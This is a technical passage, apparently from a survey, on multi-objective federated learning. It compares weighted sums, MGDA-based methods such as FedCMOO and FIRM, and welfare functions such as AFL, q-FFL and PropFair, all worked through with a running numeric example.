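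Objectives that use different kinds of loss differ in scale. Askin and colleagues gave the two digits in each image different loss functions and trained a network on the unweighted average of the two losses. The network recognised one digit 93.4% of the time and the other 10.5% of the time, which is about chance. Their algorithm FedCMOO, designed to find updates that improve all the losses, reached 70.3% and 95.0% respectively.

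This is evidence against equal weights on mismatched scales, but not against weighted sums in general, because the comparison did not include rescaled losses or tuned weights. Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which many methods that adapt to the gradients could not clearly beat a weighted sum with well-tuned, or even random, weights. Those methods can also have trouble with mismatched scales. Tripathy and colleagues ran one of them, FMGDA, on intensive-care records, and its predictions of length of stay were off by 2.79 days on average, compared with 2.10 for FedAvg. They attribute the larger error to the different scales of the losses for yes-or-no predictions and for length of stay.

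FedHV, the 2026 method of Dehghanpour and colleagues, avoids the problem by measuring each loss against a reference loss r_j. It minimises

−Σ_j log(r_j − f_j(θ)),

which amounts to giving objective j a weight proportional to 1/(r_j − f_j). An objective that is close to its reference, and so doing badly, gets more weight. If we multiply a loss and its reference by ten, the formula changes only by a constant, so the optimum doesn't move.

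The references determine the trade-off. With both references at 1, the running example ends at t = 0.5, and lowering the first reference to 0.5 moves it to about 0.37. FedHV takes its references from a short calibration run with equal weights, so clients cannot influence them. Adding weights to the logarithms would give clients some influence over the trade-off. *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization* (2024) proves that, for convex losses, suitable weights exist for every weakly Pareto-optimal point below the references.

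Dehghanpour and colleagues tested FedHV in six settings with image data. Its average accuracy was higher than that of FedCMOO and a stochastic version of FMGDA in five of them. In a comparison that included equal weights, FedHV had the highest accuracy on the worst task in four settings. It adds only two numbers per objective to each client's communication in each round.

### One training run per weight vector

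If nobody knows the clients' weights at training time, a server can train models for many different weights and let clients choose later. This approach is called decomposition, because it splits one problem with several objectives into many problems with one. Hartmann, Danoy and colleagues (2023), in *MOFL/D*, brought it to federated learning. Their server repeats the following cycle:

1. It generates a batch of weight vectors, using earlier results to decide where to look.
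2. For each vector, it runs a complete federated training in which all clients minimise the same weighted sum.
3. It evaluates each finished model on every objective, using a validation dataset of its own.
4. It adds the new models to its collection and discards any that another model dominates.

In the running example, eleven runs with weights 0, 0.1, …, 1 would produce models at t = 0, 0.1, …, 1, including all three clients' ideals. Since MOFL/D uses weighted sums, it would still miss the non-convex parts of a front.

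Hartmann and colleagues compared federations of two, three and five clients with a client training alone on three simulated control problems: collecting treasure with a submarine, driving a mine cart and landing a spacecraft. They scored each collection of models by its hypervolume, the volume of the region of outcomes that the models dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. When every run started from scratch, the federations' hypervolume was 3 to 7% higher than the lone client's on the mine cart and 4 to 8% higher on the lander. Hypervolume differed little on the simpler submarine problem.

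Searching this way takes a lot of computation. One search took 100 complete federated trainings for the submarine and 250 for each of the other two problems, and all the experiments together took about 1,450 hours on a machine with 128 processor cores. The lander has four objectives, so covering its front to an accuracy of 0.1 could take about a thousand models. Hartmann and colleagues tried to save time by starting some runs from a model trained for similar weights. On the mine cart, this always lowered the hypervolume because the search kept finding models close to ones it already had. In four of nine configurations, the hypervolume fell below the lone client's.

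In their later survey, Hartmann and colleagues suggest that one federation could train candidates with different weights at the same time, but report that no algorithm did this yet. Guo and colleagues have since trained a few models together in FedFew, using a set version of the smooth Tchebycheff formula from *Few for Many* (2024). For language models, MODPO uses one training run per weight vector.

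Tripathy and colleagues criticise MOFL/D for assuming that all clients have the same objectives, and say that its separate training runs limit how far it can scale. Their FedCARE (2026) runs a single federated training without decomposition, on the patient features that all hospitals record, using updates designed to improve all the objectives. Each hospital then fine-tunes its own copy of the model, adding the features that only it records.

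On intensive-care records, FedCARE averaged an AUROC of 0.847 on the yes-or-no predictions, compared with 0.813 for FedAvg. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) FedCARE's average error in predicting length of stay was 1.47 days, compared with 2.10 for FedAvg. On diabetes patients' records, its AUROC was 0.782, compared with 0.695, and its error was 1.98 days, compared with 2.91.

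Much of this advantage probably comes from the fine-tuning. When half of each hospital's features were private, the shared model alone reached 0.794 on the intensive-care records, compared with 0.843 after fine-tuning. When a tenth were private, the figures were 0.841 and 0.846. Tripathy and colleagues did not test FedAvg followed by the same fine-tuning, which would have shown how much the multi-objective training contributes. FedCARE also does not accept preference weights. A hospital can choose its objectives, but FedCARE balances them using a formula based on the gradients.

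*Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) recovers a whole front of Pareto-stationary solutions for a model trained in one place, using about as much computation as one ordinary training run. Someone still has to pick a preference vector before the model can be deployed.

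## Finding a shared direction of improvement across a federation

A weighted sum requires choosing weights before training starts. Another family of methods avoids this by finding, at each step, a direction in which every loss falls, and stopping when none exists. The basic version is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published under that name in 2012.

### How MGDA chooses a direction

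One step goes like this:

1. Compute the gradient g_j of every loss at the current parameters θ.
2. Find the non-negative weights λ_j, summing to one, that make the combined gradient g = Σ_j λ_j g_j as short as possible.
3. If g has length zero, stop. Otherwise replace θ with θ − ηg, where η is a small step size.

The shortest combination works because g_j·g is at least ‖g‖² for every j. If it were smaller for some j, shifting a little weight to g_j would give a shorter combination. Loss j falls at the rate g_j·g as the model moves in the direction −g, so a small enough step lowers every loss.

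Take a model with two parameters and gradients of (5, 0) and (−2, 1). Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give the shortest combination, (0.1, 0.7), and a step against it lowers both losses by about 0.5η. The plain average of the gradients is (1.5, 0.5), and a step against it lowers the first loss by about 7.5η but raises the second by about 2.5η. MGDA avoids this increase, but the sum of the losses falls only a fifth as fast as with the plain average.

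In the running example, the gradients at t = 0.7 are 1.4 and −0.6. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 cancel them, so MGDA stops without taking a step. The same happens at any t from 0 to 1, because all these values are Pareto stationary. If training starts at t = 1.5, both gradients are positive, and small steps bring t down to 1. If it starts at t = −0.5, t rises to 0. The compromise therefore depends on the starting point, not on the clients' weights.

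A neural network usually starts far from any stationary point, so MGDA can improve every objective at first. Where it stops still depends on the initial parameters and the path it takes from there.

### FedMGDA+ and the clients who sit out a round

*FedMGDA+* (Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues, 2020), an early federated version, treats each client's loss as one objective. In every round, a random subset of clients trains locally and sends updates to the server. The server scales each update to length one, finds the shortest weighted combination of the scaled updates, and moves the model in that direction. Because of this scaling, a client gains nothing by multiplying its loss by a hundred.

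The server can also keep each weight within ε of a preset value. With ε = 0, it averages the scaled updates with fixed weights, as FedAvg does with unscaled updates, and with ε = 1, it runs unrestricted MGDA. The cone in CR-FMOL, a 2025 algorithm by Rao and colleagues, serves a similar purpose.

Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues stress that their method never sacrifices a participating client for the benefit of others, and they expect this to encourage clients to join. The guarantee does not cover clients left out of a round. Suppose the server draws two of the three clients in the running example for each round, uses unrestricted weights and starts at t = 0.7. If it draws B with A1 or A2, their gradients point in opposite directions and cancel, so t does not change. If it draws A1 and A2, both gradients point the same way and t moves towards 0.1, and no pair moves it back. The model ends at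 0.1, where B's regret is 0.49, although no round raised the loss of a client that took part in it.

Drawing subsets of clients is meant to keep MGDA from stalling, which can happen when there are more clients than parameters. With all three clients in every round, it would stall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.8. Subsets let the model move again, but only by leaving out the clients who would have blocked the move.

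### FMGDA and FSMGDA: one update per objective

Yang and colleagues apply MGDA to the objectives instead of the clients. Their 2023 framework puts every loss in a matrix F, with a row for each objective and a column for each client. A second, binary matrix records which client has which objective.

If each client has its own single objective, this is the problem FedMGDA+ addresses. If all clients share all objectives, as in the running example, the grid contains only ones, so A1's weight of 0.9 and B's weight of 0.2 on the first loss both appear as 1. The method can stop at t = 0.05, even though all three clients would prefer 0.1.

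The framework has two algorithms, FMGDA and FSMGDA. In each round of FMGDA, a client trains a separate copy of the shared model for each of its objectives, taking K gradient steps on all its data. It sends the server the accumulated gradient for each objective. The server averages these over the clients that have the objective, finds the shortest combination of the averages and uses it to update the shared model. FSMGDA does the same with gradients from small batches.

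For non-convex losses, the squared length of the combined gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds of FMGDA, which uses full gradients, and to 1/√T for FSMGDA, which uses batches. Making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many rounds of FMGDA or a hundred times as many of FSMGDA. For strongly convex losses, the rates improve to exponential for FMGDA and roughly 1/T for FSMGDA. These all match the rates for federated training with one objective.

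When gradients are estimated from batches, their noise averages out if the weights are fixed, but MGDA's update direction can be biased. MGDA computes its weights from the same noisy gradients that it then combines, so the errors in the weights and gradients are correlated. Yang and colleagues get around the bias by assuming that part of the noise shrinks along with the learning rate, an assumption Askin and colleagues call impractical.

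In tests on images with two overlapping digits, FMGDA and FSMGDA needed far fewer communication rounds when clients did more local training. Reaching a loss of 0.01 on each digit took over 80 rounds with one local step per round, but only five or six with twenty. Each client still sends one update per objective, so traffic grows with the number of objectives.

### FedCMOO: finding the weights before local training

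FedCMOO, which Askin and colleagues proposed in 2024, removes this growth. To find the weights, the server needs only the inner products of the gradients, because

‖Σ_j λ_j g_j‖² = Σ_j Σ_k λ_j λ_k (g_j·g_k).

For M objectives, that is an M-by-M table, regardless of the model's size. Each client computes its gradients for all objectives and compresses them into a message the size of one model. The server estimates the table from these messages, adjusts the objectives' weights, and sends the weights to the clients. Each client then trains on the weighted sum of its losses and returns a single update.

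A client thus uploads about two models' worth of numbers per round, however many objectives there are. That is no less than FSMGDA sends with two objectives, but only a twentieth of what it sends with forty.

Training on the weighted sum also avoids the drift seen in FSMGDA, where a client's model copies for different objectives move apart during local training and the server combines them only at the end of the round. On images that paired a digit with a piece of clothing, FedCMOO recognised 95.5% of the digits and 78.8% of the clothes, compared with 93.0% and 75.4% for FSMGDA. The gap was larger on a set of face photographs with 40 objectives.

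FedCMOO starts with equal weights and changes them gradually, so the step size for the weights affects which compromise it reaches. Suppose the running example starts at t = 0.7. Equal weights pull t towards 0.5, while the weights shift towards the pair that would cancel the gradients at the current t. If the step sizes for the model and the weights are small and equal, t settles at 0.6. A larger step size for the weights leaves t closer to 0.7, and a smaller one brings it closer to 0.5. If the weights don't change, the method is FedAvg on a fixed weighted sum.

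Askin and colleagues acknowledge that FedCMOO, like most such methods, finds an arbitrary Pareto solution. For this reason, the survey by Hartmann and colleagues puts it in the same class as Yang and colleagues' algorithm. A variant, FedCMOO-Pref, gives users some control by accepting target ratios between the losses. With equal ratios on images that combined a photograph and a digit, it raised accuracy on the harder photographs from 57.4% to 63.6% and lowered accuracy on the digits from 96.8% to 89.1%. It also needed more rounds.

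In *A Momentum-Based Variance-Reduced Algorithm for Federated Multiobjective Optimization*, Zhao, You and colleagues (2026) get faster convergence but go back to having clients send one message per objective. Each client computes a batch's gradient twice, at the current model and at the previous round's model. Much of the batch's noise appears in both gradients, so subtracting one from the other gives a fairly clean measure of how the gradient has changed. The client uses this difference to update the previous round's average. The squared length of the combined gradient then shrinks in proportion to T^(−2/3), so making it a hundred times smaller takes a thousand times as many rounds, whereas FSMGDA and FedCMOO need ten thousand times as many. The proof requires every client to take part in every round, which is realistic for forty hospitals but not for a million phones.

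### FIRM: resolving the conflict on each client

Even two model-sized messages are a lot for a language model, and FedCMOO makes clients wait for the server's weights in the middle of each round. In FIRM, the 2025 algorithm of Nourzad and colleagues, each client finds its own weights instead. The shared model learns from reward models, which score its answers on each objective. A client's local step has four parts:

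1. It generates answers to a batch of prompts and scores them with every reward model.
2. It computes one gradient per objective with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
3. It finds the weights λ that minimise ‖Σ_j λ_j g_j‖² + (β/2) Σ_j λ_j².
4. It updates its copy of the model with the combined gradient.

Clients train only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a language model whose other parameters stay fixed. After several local steps, each client sends its adapters to the server, which averages them across clients as in FedAvg.

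The β term is the regulariser. It favours equal weights, to stop clients from choosing very different weights because of chance differences between their batches. Suppose one client measures gradients of 1.00 and 1.01 for a single parameter, and another measures 1.01 and 1.00. Plain MGDA puts all the weight on the smaller gradient, so the first client chooses weights of 1 and 0, and the second chooses 0 and 1. With β = 0.05, the first chooses about 0.7 and 0.3, and the second about 0.3 and 0.7.

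Nourzad and colleagues call the resulting error multi-objective disagreement drift. In this tiny case it does no harm, because either choice gives nearly the same step. It matters more when the objectives' gradients differ and the noise is large, as it often is in reinforcement learning. They prove that two clients' weights differ by at most a constant times the largest difference between their gradients, divided by β. The drift then adds an error of order

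√(M³) · αK / (β√B)

to the convergence bound, where M is the number of objectives, α the learning rate, K the number of local steps and B the batch size. Doubling β or quadrupling the batch size halves this term.

The bound keeps improving as β grows, but a very large β makes every client weight the objectives equally, regardless of its gradients. The clients then agree perfectly because they all train on the plain average of the objectives, and a step may again improve one objective while worsening another.

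The regulariser can also encode preferences among the objectives. Nourzad and colleagues replace it with Σ_j λ_j²/p_j, where a larger p_j reduces the penalty for putting weight on objective j. At a stopping point, the combined gradient is zero, so the first term is at its minimum and small changes in the weights barely affect it. The weights must therefore minimise the regulariser alone, which makes them proportional to p. With exact gradients, FIRM can thus stop only where gradient descent on the sum of the objectives weighted by p could also stop.

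Nourzad and colleagues say that their method avoids the pitfalls of weighted sums, but this argument suggests that it eventually reproduces them. In the running example, p = (0.9, 0.1) leads to t = 0.1 from any start, and the original regulariser leads to t = 0.5. Convergence can be very slow, though. With β = 0.05, t moves towards 0.5 at about 1% of the speed of plain averaging, so a short run may still end near the first stationary point it reaches.

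| Algorithm | Losses it balances | Where it finds the weights | Upload per client per round | Squared length of combined gradient after T rounds, non-convex losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedMGDA+ | One per client | Server | One update | Tends to zero, no general rate |
| FMGDA | One per objective, averaged over clients | Server | One update per objective | 1/T |
| FSMGDA | One per objective, averaged over clients | Server | One update per objective | 1/√T |
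| FedCMOO | One per objective, averaged over clients | Server | About two updates' worth | 1/√T |
| Zhao and colleagues' algorithm | One per objective, averaged over clients | Server | One update per objective | T^(−2/3) |
| FIRM | Each client's own objectives | Client | One update | (log T)/T, plus errors from batch noise and drift |

### FIRM's experiments

Nourzad and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, for helpfulness and harmlessness over 16 rounds with eight clients, using prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and β = 0.01. They compared FIRM with FedCMOO-A, an adaptation of FedCMOO in which the server finds the weights from uncompressed gradients. FIRM reached higher and steadier helpfulness scores with similar harmlessness. The researchers suspect that the server's weights were out of date by the time clients used them, which would explain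 why the weights swung back and forth under FedCMOO-A.

An experiment with two clients compared training with and without the regulariser. Without it (β = 0), the clients' weights diverged, harmlessness stayed low and helpfulness levelled off near 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. With it (β = 0.05), the weights stayed close together and the model reached a better trade-off. This fits the theory, although two clients are very few for a test of drift in a federation.

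The preference vector also worked as intended, since raising the preference for one objective raised its reward in the final model. When the researchers asked whether it is all right to shoot someone who breaks in, the model trained mainly for helpfulness began with "Certainly, you can shoot them" and added cautions afterwards, while the one trained mainly for harmlessness answered no and suggested calling the police.

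Each of these models used one preference vector for the whole federation. If A1, A2 and B in the running example used their own weights as p and took one small local step per round, the shared model would settle at about 0.31, close to FedAvg's 0.33. Letting clients set their own vectors would therefore still produce an average of their preferences.

The theory does not cover such clients because it assumes that all clients have identical rewards, which leaves sampling noise as the only source of disagreement drift. It also replaces PPO with a simpler algorithm. In one experiment, Nourzad and colleagues relaxed the assumption of identical rewards by giving half of the clients a different reward model for helpfulness, while all clients kept the same one for harmlessness. The weights followed nearly the same path as before, and the rewards stayed close to those in the original setup.

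They describe this as robustness to diverse client preferences, but the test is mild because both reward models are meant to measure helpfulness. The clients therefore differed more in how they scored an answer than in how much weight they gave helpfulness. A harder test would give half the clients A1's weights and the other half B's.

### Do these methods beat a weighted sum?

MGDA is one of a group of specialised multi-task optimisers that adjust task gradients or weights during training. Two studies from 2022 questioned whether these optimisers are worth the extra effort. Neither study was about federated learning, but the same question applies to the federated methods above.

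Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared several of these optimisers with the plain sum of the losses. They used image tasks and simulated robot control, and gave every method standard protections against overfitting, such as early stopping. No specialised optimiser consistently beat the sum, and on 50 robot tasks MGDA and two other methods each took more than a week to train, compared with about 15 hours for the sum.

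Their partial explanation is that specialised optimisers reduce overfitting by stopping before they minimise the summed loss. MGDA can stop wherever some weighted combination of the gradients is zero, which includes every point where gradient descent on the plain sum would stop and many others. In the running example, gradient descent on the sum moves from t = 0.7 to 0.5, while MGDA stays at 0.7. Stopping short can help a network that would otherwise memorise its training data, but other methods give the same benefit with less computation.

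Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, varied the task weights instead of keeping them equal. They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, with French making up 10% to 90% of the examples. The results traced out a trade-off front, and all the specialised methods fell on this front. In most runs, the weights that these methods adapt during training barely changed, so they were effectively fixed.

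Xin and colleagues attribute many of the gains reported elsewhere to poorly tuned baselines. In their tests, results varied six to seven times as much across only three widely spaced learning rates as across random seeds. Computing a separate gradient for each task also cut training speed by more than half. When they used that time to train a deeper model with a weighted sum, it did better on both languages.

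Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, replied that weighted sums cannot reach the whole front in some models. They studied linear networks in which all tasks share a layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its best loss at once. If it has fewer, the tasks conflict, and the achievable results form several curved surfaces. A balanced Pareto optimum can lie in the valley where these surfaces meet, and no weights select that point, just as none selected the middling drone model.

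For a shared layer with a single unit, weighted sums reach the whole Pareto front if and only if we can flip the signs of the tasks' best predictions so that no two are negatively correlated. Flipping a sign doesn't affect the losses a task can achieve, because each task has its own final layer that can reverse it. Such a choice of signs always exists for two tasks, but becomes very unlikely as the number of tasks grows if their best predictions point in random directions.

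Another test used data from robot arms, with three tasks that violate the condition. 100,000 random sets of weights produced models that clustered near the corners and edges of the Pareto front, where one or two tasks do well and the rest badly. MGDA found a balanced model in the middle.

This does not contradict the translation results, which Hu, Xian and colleagues say they are not trying to refute. Their proofs cover only linear networks whose shared layer has either one unit or one fewer unit than there are tasks. They also note that randomising between networks makes the whole front reachable again, as with the drone lotteries. MGDA can therefore find some models that a weighted sum can't, but there was no sign that this mattered for the large networks in the 2022 studies.

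Later work has moved towards finding good weights with little computation. In *AutoScale* (2025), Yang, Ikemura and colleagues compared fixed weights with specialised optimisers on street scenes. On the Cityscapes dataset, equal weights did 10.6% worse on average than a separate network for each task, while the best of 20 sets of weights did 1.4% better. On a larger driving dataset, the best weights did 0.4% better than separate networks, and MGDA did 5.6% worse.

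Good weights tended to give the tasks gradients of similar length and losses of similar size. AutoScale uses such measurements, taken from specialised optimisers, to pick weights early in a single training run, then minimises a weighted sum with those weights fixed for the rest of training.

The ordinary optimiser, which turns a gradient into a parameter update, may also matter. *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports that one such optimiser, Muon, handles several tasks well by itself. On a small test problem, the specialised methods CAGrad and FairGrad failed to reach the Pareto front from some starting points.

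A federation cannot easily copy the search for weights, since trying 20 sets would take 20 complete federated trainings. An adaptive method therefore has some appeal when nobody has stated preferences and the losses have very different scales. When clients have stated their weights, there is less to search for, and the obvious baseline is to apply those weights to properly scaled losses and sum them. Neither the FedCMOO nor the FIRM experiments compare against this baseline.

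## Welfare functions: choosing among Pareto-optimal models

In the running example, dominance leaves only the values of t from 0.1 to 0.8. To pick one of them, we need a welfare function, which turns the clients' losses into a single number for the group. Federated algorithms already contain such functions, since any way of combining clients' losses determines how much each client counts. *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues, 2022) matches several well-known algorithms to principles from social choice theory, which studies how groups should turn individual preferences into decisions.

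### The same sum with different weights

Most of these algorithms minimise a sum of the form

Σ_i p_i φ(f_i(θ)),

where f_i is client i's loss, p_i is a weight fixed in advance (usually the client's share of the data) and φ is an increasing function. The gradient of this sum is Σ_i p_i φ′(f_i) ∇f_i. Each algorithm therefore behaves like FedAvg with client i's weight changed from p_i to p_i φ′(f_i). If φ gets steeper as the loss rises, clients with high losses count for more.

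| Algorithm | Principle | Training minimises | Weight on client i, up to a common factor | t in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Utilitarian | Σ p_i f_i | p_i | 0.333 |
| Agnostic federated learning (AFL) | Egalitarian | max f_i | All on the clients with the highest loss | 0.5 |
| q-FFL | Related to α-fairness | Σ p_i f_i^(q+1) | p_i f_i^q | 0.415 for q = 1, 0.471 for q = 5 |
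| TERM | None named | Σ p_i exp(αf_i) | p_i exp(αf_i) | 0.364 for α = 1 |
| PropFair | Nash bargaining | −Σ p_i log(M − f_i) | p_i/(M − f_i) | 0.372 for M = 1 |

The values of t assume equal amounts of data. Each is again 0.1 + 0.7λ_B, where λ_B is B's share of the total weight. That share is a third under FedAvg, 39% under PropFair and 57% under AFL.

Later work on federated learning uses these terms too. *Cost-Free Personalization via Information-Geometric Projection in Bayesian Federated Learning* (2025), for example, uses the accuracy of the worst-served 10% of clients as its egalitarian measure.

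### Smallest worst loss and smallest worst regret

An egalitarian can minimise either the highest loss or the highest regret, and the two rules choose different models:

| Rule | t | Loss of A1 and of A2 | Loss of B | Regret of A1 and of A2 | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest sum of losses | 0.333 | 0.144 | 0.378 | 0.054 | 0.218 |
| Highest Nash product (M = 1) | 0.372 | 0.164 | 0.343 | 0.074 | 0.183 |
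| Smallest worst regret | 0.45 | 0.213 | 0.283 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| Smallest worst loss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The difference comes from the lowest loss each client can reach, which is 0.09 for A1 and A2 but 0.16 for B. The worst-loss rule compensates B for the conflict between its own objectives, which no other client caused. The worst-regret rule subtracts each client's lowest loss first, so it puts t halfway between the two ideals. Minimizing the sum of losses gives the same t as minimizing the sum of regrets, because subtracting a constant from each client's loss doesn't move the optimum.

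*Agnostic Federated Learning* (AFL; Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) minimises the worst loss because the clients who train a model may not resemble the people who use it. In the paper's example, a model is trained mostly on data from expensive phones, 70% of them owned by technical users, and then serves a public in which technical users make up 5%. Since nobody knows the eventual mix of users, AFL minimises the loss on the worst mix. If any mix is possible, the worst one consists entirely of the client with the highest loss.

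They also prove that ordinary federated learning can have a higher worst loss than AFL however much data there is. Their proof uses two clients that share a single input. Client 1's label is always 1, while client 2's is 0 or 1 equally often. A model trained on equal amounts of their data gives label 1 a probability of 0.75, and its logarithmic losses are 0.29 for client 1 and 0.84 for client 2. AFL lowers the probability to 0.5, which brings both losses to 0.69.

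AFL's answer serves client 1 poorly, raising its loss by 0.41 compared with the ordinary average while lowering client 2's by only 0.14. Client 2's labels are random with equal odds, so no model could get its loss below 0.69. Minimising the worst regret would set the probability at 0.8, further from AFL's answer than the ordinary average is.

### Worst-case rules and clients with little data

A client with few examples can have a high loss by bad luck, and AFL will then shift the whole model towards it. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which two clients draw from the same distribution, where a point's side, left or right, predicts its label 90% of the time. Each client has four examples, and by chance all of one client's examples follow the pattern and all of the other's break it. Any rule that fits one client better than chance fits the other worse than chance, so no rule can bring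 the worse-off client's training error below 50%. AFL may therefore produce a classifier that ignores which side a point is on and is wrong half the time on new data, while the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time.

Mohri and colleagues' guarantee for new data depends on the size of the smallest client's sample. According to *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021), this makes the guarantee loose for phones, which typically hold only a few hundred examples. The paper pools clients into larger groups and protects the worst-off group, an approach Mohri and colleagues also recommend when there are many clients. The drawback is that losses average out within each group. If we pooled B with A2 in the running example, the worst loss would be smallest at t = 0.45 instead of t = 0.5.

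PropFair is less exposed to this problem because it keeps the weights p_i, which are small for clients with few examples. But the small weights give these clients little influence over the model, which AFL was meant to prevent.

### Between the sum and the worst case

Network engineers have long faced a similar choice when they divide bandwidth among users. One of their tools is α-fairness, which maximises

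Σ_i p_i u_i^(1−α)/(1−α),

where u_i is user i's utility. At α = 0 this is the utilitarian sum, and as α grows it approaches the egalitarian rule. At α = 1 the formula divides by zero, and Σ_i p_i log u_i takes its place.

*Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) adapted this idea as q-FFL, which raises each client's loss to the power q+1, so q = 0 gives FedAvg and a very large q gives AFL. In its algorithm, q-FedAvg, each client multiplies its update by its loss to the power q. The client also sends a number that the server uses to set a safe step size, so engineers can tune the learning rate once, at q = 0, and reuse it for other values of q.

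Because q-FFL uses losses instead of utilities, it is related to α-fairness but not identical to it, and it omits the case α = 1. The corresponding objective would be Σ_i p_i log f_i, and minimising it would favour unequal losses. With equal weights, for example, losses of 1/3 and 2/3 give a lower value than losses of 1/2 and 1/2 because their product is smaller.

Li and colleagues define fairness as uniform accuracy across devices and measure it mainly by variance, which can be a misleading measure of success. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, compare costs of 1 and 2 for two people with costs of 3 and 3. Both people prefer the unequal outcome, but the equal one scores better on the Gini index and several other inequality measures. Minimising the q-FFL formula avoids this problem because the formula rises whenever any client's loss rises.

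### The Nash solution

PropFair fills the gap at α = 1. It sets client i's utility to M − f_i, for some constant M, and maximises the product of the utilities, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. This is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash derived in 1950 for two people who must agree on an outcome. If the set of achievable utilities is convex, it is the only solution that satisfies four axioms:

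- **Pareto optimality:** no other outcome dominates the solution.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal utilities.
- **Scale equivariance:** multiplying one party's utilities by a positive constant does not change which outcome wins.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if some losing outcomes become unavailable, the same outcome still wins.

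Zhang and colleagues list monotonicity as the fourth axiom. In bargaining theory, however, that name usually refers to the condition that Kalai and Smorodinsky used to replace Nash's fourth axiom in 1975, which leads to a different solution. The symmetry axiom also requires equal weights p_i, whereas PropFair normally weights clients by their data.

The solution has an intuitive reading as proportional fairness. At the Nash solution u*, moving to any other achievable u gives

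Σ_i p_i (u_i − u_i*)/u_i* ≤ 0,

so the average percentage change in utility is never positive. With two equally weighted clients, a 2% gain for one would have to cost the other at least 2%. This equivalence again needs a convex set of achievable utilities, which neural networks do not guarantee.

In Nash's problem, a utility of zero is what a party gets if the talks fail. PropFair has no such talks, and its zero is simply a loss of M. The choice matters a good deal:

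| M | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t in the running example | 0.414 | 0.372 | 0.352 | 0.341 |

As M falls towards 0.25, the lowest achievable worst loss, t approaches the egalitarian 0.5. As M grows, t approaches the utilitarian 0.333. Zhang and colleagues tried M values of 2, 3, 4 and 5 on each dataset and kept the one that performed best. That is normal practice for a technical setting, but M also determines how much priority the worst-off clients get.

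### Comparing one client's loss with another's

The sum and the worst-case rules both assume that a loss of 0.2 means the same thing for every client. Suppose B reports its losses in units half as large, so that every number doubles. B's ideal is still 0.8, and it would make the same choices as before. But the sum of losses now gives B as much weight as A1 and A2 together, and the utilitarian model moves from 0.333 to 0.45.

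Each client's preference weights in the example sum to one by convention, which does not avoid the problem. The normalised weights describe how a client trades one objective against the other, but not how much it cares about the result. If B cared twice as much as the others about both objectives, its weights might be 0.4 and 1.6, and dividing by their total would turn them back into 0.2 and 0.8.

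Changing the units of a client's utility doesn't change which model maximizes the Nash product. If we double B's utility, every product doubles, so the same model still has the largest. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) describes a game in which rescaling one player's utility changes the utilitarian measure of efficiency but not the Nash measure. PropFair has this property only if M changes with the client's units, but it uses one M for all clients. With M fixed at 1, doubling B's loss moves PropFair's answer from 0.372 to 0.513, a larger shift than the sum's.

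Another popular remedy is to divide each client's loss by its range, the gap between its best and worst values. Hall and colleagues show that this makes the ranking of two outcomes depend on a third. Suppose two people have costs of (2, 4) under x, (4, 2) under y and (3, 3) under z. Both ranges are 2, so x and y tie. If the costs of z change to (1, 8), the ranges become 3 and 6 and x ranks above y, although the costs of x and y have not changed. Similarly, in the running example, the normalised sum is lowest at t = 0.333 if we measure the ranges over t from 0.1 to 0.8, but at t = 0.371 if we measure them over t from 0 to 1, although no client wants the extra models.

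Hall and colleagues also explain that if the group's ranking respects unanimous preferences, ignores irrelevant alternatives and changes continuously with the costs, it depends only on the vector of individual costs. These axioms leave the form of the welfare function open; it depends on which comparisons between people we accept. Axiomatic arguments for summing individual costs start from Harsanyi's theorem.

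In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), Caradonna and Raines treat utilities as comparable when they share a unit, meaning a change to the outcome that adds the same amount to everyone's utility, whatever the starting outcome. Money is such a unit if an extra dollar is worth the same to each person at every level of wealth. Caradonna and Raines show that, for people who maximise expected utility, Harsanyi's sum, the sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1, and the Nash product are all sums of comparable utilities that differ only in the unit. If preferences are varied enough, every valid sum is one of these three or a simple combination of them.

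This narrows the options considerably but does not determine which one to use. Caradonna and Raines say that choosing a unit requires further economic or normative reasons, and they do not claim that their utilities measure what people feel. An operator who minimises the sum of normalised losses has therefore judged whose losses matter, and training data cannot confirm that judgement.

### Limits on harm, and the cost of sensitivity

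A designer can also protect the worst-off by keeping the sum as the welfare function and capping the harm to anyone. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives rules that maximise total welfare subject to bounds on harm to individuals or groups, for cases where each person's utility is linear in a fixed set of features. It illustrates them with human preferences over kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. In the running example, a cap of 0.15 on every client's regret would move the utilitarian model from 0.333 to 0.413, and no model could meet a cap below 0.1225. The cap makes the protection explicit but still requires comparing one client's regret with another's.

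Sensitivity to the worst-off also conflicts with privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result, usually by adding noise. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that one person with zero welfare brings both the Nash product and the minimum to zero, however well off everyone else is. Hiding one person's influence would therefore take a lot of noise. A sum of bounded numbers is much easier to protect because it changes little when one person's data change.

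### Core stability

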